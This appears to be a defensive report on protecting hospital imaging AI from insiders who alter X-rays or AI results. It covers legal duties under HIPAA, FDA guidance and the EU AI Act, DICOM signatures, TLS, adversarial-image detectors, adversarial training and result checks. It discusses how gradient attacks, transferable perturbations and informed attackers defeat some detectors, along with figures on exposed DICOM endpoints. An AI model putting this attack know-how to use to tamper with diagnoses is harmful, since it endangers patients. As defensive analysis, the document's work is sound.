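HIPAA is the main US law on the privacy and security of health data. The eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, a regulation under HIPAA, requires organizations to restrict access to systems that hold electronic patient data, give each user a unique identity, and record and examine activity in systems that contain or use such data. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also lists reviewing system activity as a required measure.

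Whether the rule covers a weights file depends largely on where the file is stored. An AI platform that holds working copies of X-rays contains patient data, so the hospital must record activity on it, which should include any copying of the weights. The eCFR's definition of access also includes the ability to use "any system resource". The same file on a development server without patient data would probably fall outside the rule. A model might itself count as patient data if someone could extract patients' information from it, but that is a harder legal question.

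The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) classifies reviewing and changing users' access rights as an "addressable" measure. An organization must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable in its circumstances. Otherwise, the organization must document why the measure is not reasonable and use an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable.

In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter rule, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. Bradley's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* says organizations would have to keep an inventory of AI technologies that interact with patient data. Frost Brown Todd's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance* adds that the proposal addresses patient data in training sets, prediction models and algorithm data. McGuireWoods points out that HHS asked for comments on AI instead of proposing stronger protections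 for the data AI uses. These accounts are compatible. The inventory could help a hospital find copies of its model, but the rule would still focus on patient data, not model weights.

The proposal would also require an organization to notify certain others within 24 hours when a worker's access to their systems changes or ends. This could help a hospital that would not otherwise know a vendor's engineer had left.

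Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved the expected final rule on these changes from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. The law firm suspects that only some of the proposals will survive. The proposal calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, and the EHR Association, in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (November 2026), was still asking HHS to specify which standards count. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the current rule remains in effect. The US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services* (December 2026) reviews a new HIPAA rule, but that rule changes the separate Privacy Rule.

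Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to show the FDA how they will keep the devices secure and deal with new vulnerabilities. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends controls on who can use a device and protection for its code and data, which can include a model's weights. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, mentions model theft and evasion. Guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers usually have to explain to the FDA how they have dealt with the risks it describes. Neither the law nor the guidance directly specifies which hospital employees may read a weights file.

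Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to describing gradient attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably protected against adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks", which could include theft of the weights. But it describes attackers as "unauthorised third parties", so it is less clear how far the duty extends to an employee with legitimate access. The duty falls on the provider, normally the manufacturer, though a hospital that builds its own model may become a provider.

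The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2027 to AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Neither date has arrived, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to set out minimum security measures, including protection against unauthorized access. A hospital that wants limits on which vendor engineers can read the weights, or prompt notice when one of them leaves, should therefore put these terms in the contract.

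## Controls on who can alter images, and checks on images and results

A gradient attack can't harm a patient until an altered image reaches the deployed model, so controls on images still help after controls on the weights have failed. Image controls also limit attacks that use a surrogate model, which a hospital can't prevent by locking up the deployed weights.

### Write access and audit trails

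A scanner usually adds an image to the PACS by opening a network connection and sending a DICOM storage command. The connection request includes a short name for the device, called an application entity (AE) title, and some archives accept only known titles. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that this check provides little security, because the titles travel unencrypted and are easy to imitate. A device can also send a username and password, but the DICOM standard allows the server to ignore them and has no mandatory rules about who may store images.

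A hospital therefore has to set its own rules. Scanners need to add images but not replace old ones, and viewing workstations mostly need only to read them. The AI platform needs to read scans and add its findings. PACS administrators have to make corrections, but probably to names and labels more often than to pixels, so a hospital could require a second person to approve any pixel change without slowing much work. It could also keep the earlier version of every replaced image. The same limits should apply to the storage servers beneath the PACS. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) says that several hospital systems often share these servers.

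An audit trail is a permanent record of who created, changed, sent or viewed an image. It can show which account replaced an X-ray, but often only after a doctor has acted on the result. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that the audit server is an attractive target too. The people who run the PACS should therefore not administer the audit server.

Evidence about real systems comes mainly from scans of the internet. In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues searched for publicly reachable DICOM services. They found 4,021 after removing decoys and other false results, and 3,979 of these accepted a connection and a harmless test command without credentials. For ethical reasons, they did not try to read or store images, so it is unknown how many would have accepted an altered scan.

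Organizations that expose such services to the internet are probably less careful than most, and the scan could not reach the internal networks where insiders work. But those networks may not be much more secure. Security researcher Yisroel Mirsky said in *Researchers orchestrate malware attack to expose imaging vulnerabilities* (Fischer, 2019) that hospitals focus on attacks from outside and that their internal security is "lagging far behind".

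### Encrypted transfer

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that protects most websites, can protect DICOM connections. It prevents someone who controls only the network from reading or changing a scan on its way to the archive. With certificates on both sides, it also lets each machine verify the other's identity, which an AE title cannot do. If an old scanner doesn't support TLS, a hospital can put a gateway in front of it.

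*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 9,141 exposed DICOM endpoints in October 2025, of which only 410 (4.5 percent) answered over TLS.

The AI's findings need protection too, because they may be sent to the radiology information system as HL7 messages. Of the 917 HL7 endpoints that Brüggemann and colleagues found, none appeared to use genuine authentication, and only 14 showed signs of checking the sender or receiver. They did not try to change any data, but they assume an attacker could do so on almost all the endpoints. If the same is true inside a hospital, an insider may be able to change a result without altering the image.

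TLS protects an image only while it moves between machines. A PACS administrator could alter a stored X-ray and then send it over a properly encrypted connection. DICOM's *Supplement 41* introduced digital signatures for this reason, as a first step toward checking an image for as long as it exists.

### Signatures made at the scanner

A digital signature lets the AI platform check whether an image has changed since the scanner produced it:

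1. The scanner computes a cryptographic hash of the pixels and some other data.
2. The scanner encrypts the hash with a secret private key and stores the result, the signature, in the image file.
3. Just before the analysis, the AI platform computes the hash of the file it has received. It also decrypts the signature with the scanner's public key, which doesn't need to be secret.
4. If the two hashes match, the signed data are unchanged.

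The signature check doesn't depend on the perturbation budget. Changing one pixel by one step in a 12-bit file breaks the signature just as a large change does, and the hospital doesn't need to know anything about the attack.

The DICOM standard defines two main kinds of signature for images. The creator signature in DICOM (2024) verifies that the pixels have not changed since the device made the image. The authorization signature in DICOM (2026) verifies that the pixels are the ones a technician or physician saw when approving the image. The minimum creator signature covers the pixels and the examination's identifiers but not the patient's name. Staff can therefore correct a misspelled name without invalidating the signature, but the signature doesn't prove whose X-ray it is. An authorization signature must also cover any details that the approving person could check on the screen.

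DICOM (2026) still permits MD5, a hashing method that its inventors advise against, so a hospital should require a newer one from the SHA-2 family.

The next table assumes that the AI platform checks the creator signature immediately before converting the image. Its entries are inferences from how signatures work.

| Insider | Where the alteration happens | Does the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
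| Network administrator | Between the scanner and the archive | Yes |
| PACS administrator | In the archive | Yes |
| Radiographer | On the scanner, before it signs | No |
| Scanner's service engineer | Anywhere before the check, if they can use the signing key | No |
| AI platform engineer | In the converted copy, after the check | No |
| Whoever manages the list of trusted keys | Anywhere before the check | Not reliably |

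The service engineer matters because, according to DICOM, service or installation engineers typically set up the private key. A scanner could store the key in a chip that creates signatures but never releases the key, which would prevent an engineer from copying it, but not necessarily from using it while working on the scanner.

The AI platform engineer is harder to guard against. Conversion changes nearly every pixel, so the scanner's signature can't protect the converted copy. The conversion program could add a new signature for the model's server to check, but whoever controls that program could still sign an altered copy. If the hospital has separated the imaging part of the platform from the part that holds the weights, that person at least cannot compute exact gradients alone.

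A signature also gives no protection if the platform accepts images without one, because an attacker can remove it, as Eichelberg and colleagues warn. The platform should therefore treat a missing signature as a failed check when the image comes from a scanner that normally signs its images. The X-ray can still go to a radiologist while staff investigate, so a technical fault wouldn't stop the patient's care.

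### How widely hospitals use signatures

DICOM has included signatures since 2001, but hospitals appear to use them rarely. Eichelberg and colleagues reported in 2020 that very few scanners could sign images. They called this a "chicken and egg" problem because hospitals don't ask for signatures that their other devices don't support, and manufacturers see little demand. They also found no widely accepted way to issue and renew certificates across a PACS network with devices from many manufacturers. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* had already described the shortage of such infrastructure as an obstacle.

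No recent survey appears to measure how many hospitals check signatures before an AI analysis. Brüggemann and colleagues confirm that DICOM's security features are still optional for manufacturers and hospitals. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, the radiologist Benoit Desjardins advises hospitals to require these features in purchase contracts.

A hospital can start signing images without replacing its scanners. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposal for a small computer that sits beside a scanner, signs each image and forwards it to the archive. The archive can also create a signed list with secure references to every image in an examination (DICOM, 2024). Anyone who later replaced an image would also need to forge the list. Neither method detects changes made before signing.

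Some researchers prefer watermarks, which hide information in the pixels and are harder to remove than a signature. *Medical Image Data Provenance for Medical Cyber-Physical System* (2024) tested a method that embeds a fingerprint of the device in retinal photographs before they are stored. But watermarks slightly degrade the image, and no standard exists for them. They also change the AI's input, and Apostolidis and Papakostas showed that this can cause a diagnostic model to make errors.

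### Detecting adversarial images

Without signatures, a hospital can look for statistical signs that someone has altered an image. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* tests a detector that adds faint random noise to the image and runs the model again. Noise barely changes the prediction for a genuine image, but it tends to disrupt an adversarial pattern, so the prediction moves back toward the correct answer. The detector repeats this eight times and raises an alarm if the median change in the prediction exceeds a threshold.

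The researchers tested the detector on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three models for each. They attacked the models with FGSM, PGD and two related methods. On average, the detector caught 94.8 percent of the altered images and raised false alarms on 3.0 percent of the unaltered ones. The detection rate ranged from 81.7 to 99.8 percent, depending on the attack, model and type of image.

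These averages include only attacks that succeeded. In one chest X-ray test that also included failed attacks, the detector caught 86.1 percent of the attacks. A failed attack doesn't cause a wrong diagnosis, but detecting it could expose an insider before a later attempt succeeds.

False alarms would be the main practical problem. If a hospital analyzes 100,000 scans a year and an insider alters one of them, a false-alarm rate of 3 percent produces about 3,000 false alarms, or eight a day. Only about 1 alarm in 3,200 would be real. Staff may be able to manage eight extra checks a day if each is quick, but they would soon expect every alarm to be false.

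Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, instead trained detectors on altered and unaltered lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. The classifiers under attack judged whether a lesion was malignant. PGD with a budget of 0.004, about one grey level, cut their accuracy from 75.4 to 25.6 percent on CT, from 76.4 to 23.9 percent on mammograms and from 92.4 to 7.65 percent on MRI.

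The table shows how accurately three of their five detectors separated these PGD images from unaltered ones, in percent:

| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
| DenseNet | 99.7 | 99.9 | 80.5 |
| Random forest | 90.6 | 67.1 | 86.9 |

All the detectors were worse at finding smaller alterations. Joel and colleagues argue that this matters less because smaller alterations are also less likely to change the diagnosis. That is reasonable for their classifiers, but Ma and colleagues fooled other medical models by changing each pixel by at most one grey level. A hospital would therefore need to test the detector with its own model.

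In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022), Levy, Amit and colleagues found that detectors tested only against attackers who are unaware of them can fail against attackers who know about them. An insider may know which detector the hospital uses. The researchers who built the noise-based detector argue that noise makes an informed attack difficult, but they did not test one. Levy and colleagues advise hospitals to focus on securing the PACS and checking signatures before any analysis.

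### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool. Joel and colleagues compared it with their ResNet detector. Half of the test images were unaltered and half were adversarial, with a budget of 0.004. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Defense | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Detector | 75.6 | 76.4 | 74.1 |
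| Adversarial training | 75.8 | 66.6 | 87.9 |
| Both | 77.6 | 70.4 | 80.0 |

The detector removes suspicious images, and the score covers the images that remain, with a penalty for unaltered images removed by mistake. Patients whose images it removes get no AI result, whereas an adversarially trained model gives a result for every patient.

Joel and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, but these combined scores don't show by how much. On MRI, the adversarially trained model might have kept its original 92.4 percent accuracy on unaltered images and scored 83.4 percent on altered ones, or it might have scored 87.9 percent on both. The second model would be much worse for a hospital where nearly every image is genuine.

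The mammography result is disappointing even if the model lost no accuracy on unaltered images, because it was then right on only about 57 percent of altered ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. A hospital should therefore ask its vendor for separate figures on unaltered and altered images.

The figure for altered images should also come from a tester who has the trained model's weights, because adversarial training protected the shared model in Kim and colleagues' study much less against insiders than against outsiders.

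### Checking the result

A hospital can also check whether the AI's answer makes sense, which can catch errors regardless of their cause. The table compares four ways to do this. Its entries are inferences. "Faint alteration" means an adversarial pattern added after the scanner saved its original file.

| Check | Faint alteration | Visible tampering | Falsified AI result | Ordinary AI error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
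| Independent reading | Usually caught | Often missed | Usually caught | Often caught |
| Second AI model | Caught if the attack doesn't transfer | Often missed | Usually caught | Sometimes caught |
| Comparison with earlier scans | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
| Re-running from the original | Caught | Caught if it came after the original | Caught | Missed |

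**Independent reading.** The radiologist records an opinion before seeing the AI result, which prevents anchoring. This works against faint alterations because, as Mangaokar and colleagues note, a healthy X-ray still looks healthy after an attack. The AI result can already be in the PACS, as the Royal College of Radiologists recommends, if the software hides it until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. The radiologist can then use the AI as a second opinion.

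Hiding the result doesn't help a patient whose scan is still waiting to be read because the AI called it normal. A maximum waiting time for every scan, whatever the AI result, would limit that delay. If independent reading takes too long to do for every scan, a hospital could require it for a random 1 in 10. Independent reading would then have a 10 percent chance of covering a single altered scan, but an 88 percent chance of covering at least one of 20.

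Independent reading is much weaker against visible tampering. Mirsky's team used AI to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them, and asked three radiologists to diagnose 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. Fischer reports that they diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the scans with added tumors and missed it in 94 percent of those with tumors removed. After learning about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the first group and 87 percent of the second.

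A hospital can run each image through a second model. An alteration made for one model may not fool the other, so a disagreement between them can reveal an attack. The second model should differ in pretraining and training images as well as architecture, since Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks often transferred between models that shared only their pretraining. Different people should hold each model's weights, because an insider with both sets could design an alteration that fools both models.

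The two models would often disagree even on unaltered scans. If each is right on 94 percent of scans and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 11 percent, or 11,000 of 100,000 scans a year, more than three times the number of false alarms from the noise detector. A hospital could reduce the work by reviewing only cases where the first model reports nothing and the second reports something urgent.

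**Earlier scans.** Desjardins advises radiologists who suspect tampering to compare the image with other views, earlier scans and the patient's history. This can expose an image from the wrong patient, or a long-standing disease that seems to have vanished. The comparison is less useful for a collapsed lung, which can appear within hours, and for patients without earlier scans. Mangaokar and colleagues' system can also imitate a disease progressing gradually over several visits, so a series of fakes might look consistent.

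**Re-running from the original.** The hospital keeps a copy of the scanner's original file in a separate store that neither PACS administrators nor AI platform engineers can change. Another server later runs the same version of the model on that copy. If the new result differs from the recorded one by more than rounding error, someone may have altered the archived image, the converted copy or the result itself. This is the only one of the four checks that can reliably expose a change made inside the AI platform.

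The separate server can also compare the images. The AI platform normally deletes its working copy, but it could first send the server a hash of the converted image. The server would convert the original in the same way and compare the hashes. This can expose an attempted attack even if the model's answer didn't change. However, an engineer who fully controls the platform could send a false hash, so the hospital should also compare the results.

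Re-running the model on the original images takes little staff time, and a hospital could do it overnight for every scan. But a patient with a missed collapsed lung might then wait hours for the correction, so urgent scans need a faster check. Re-running also can't detect changes made before the scanner saved the original, or errors from a poisoned model, because the second run would give the same wrong answer.
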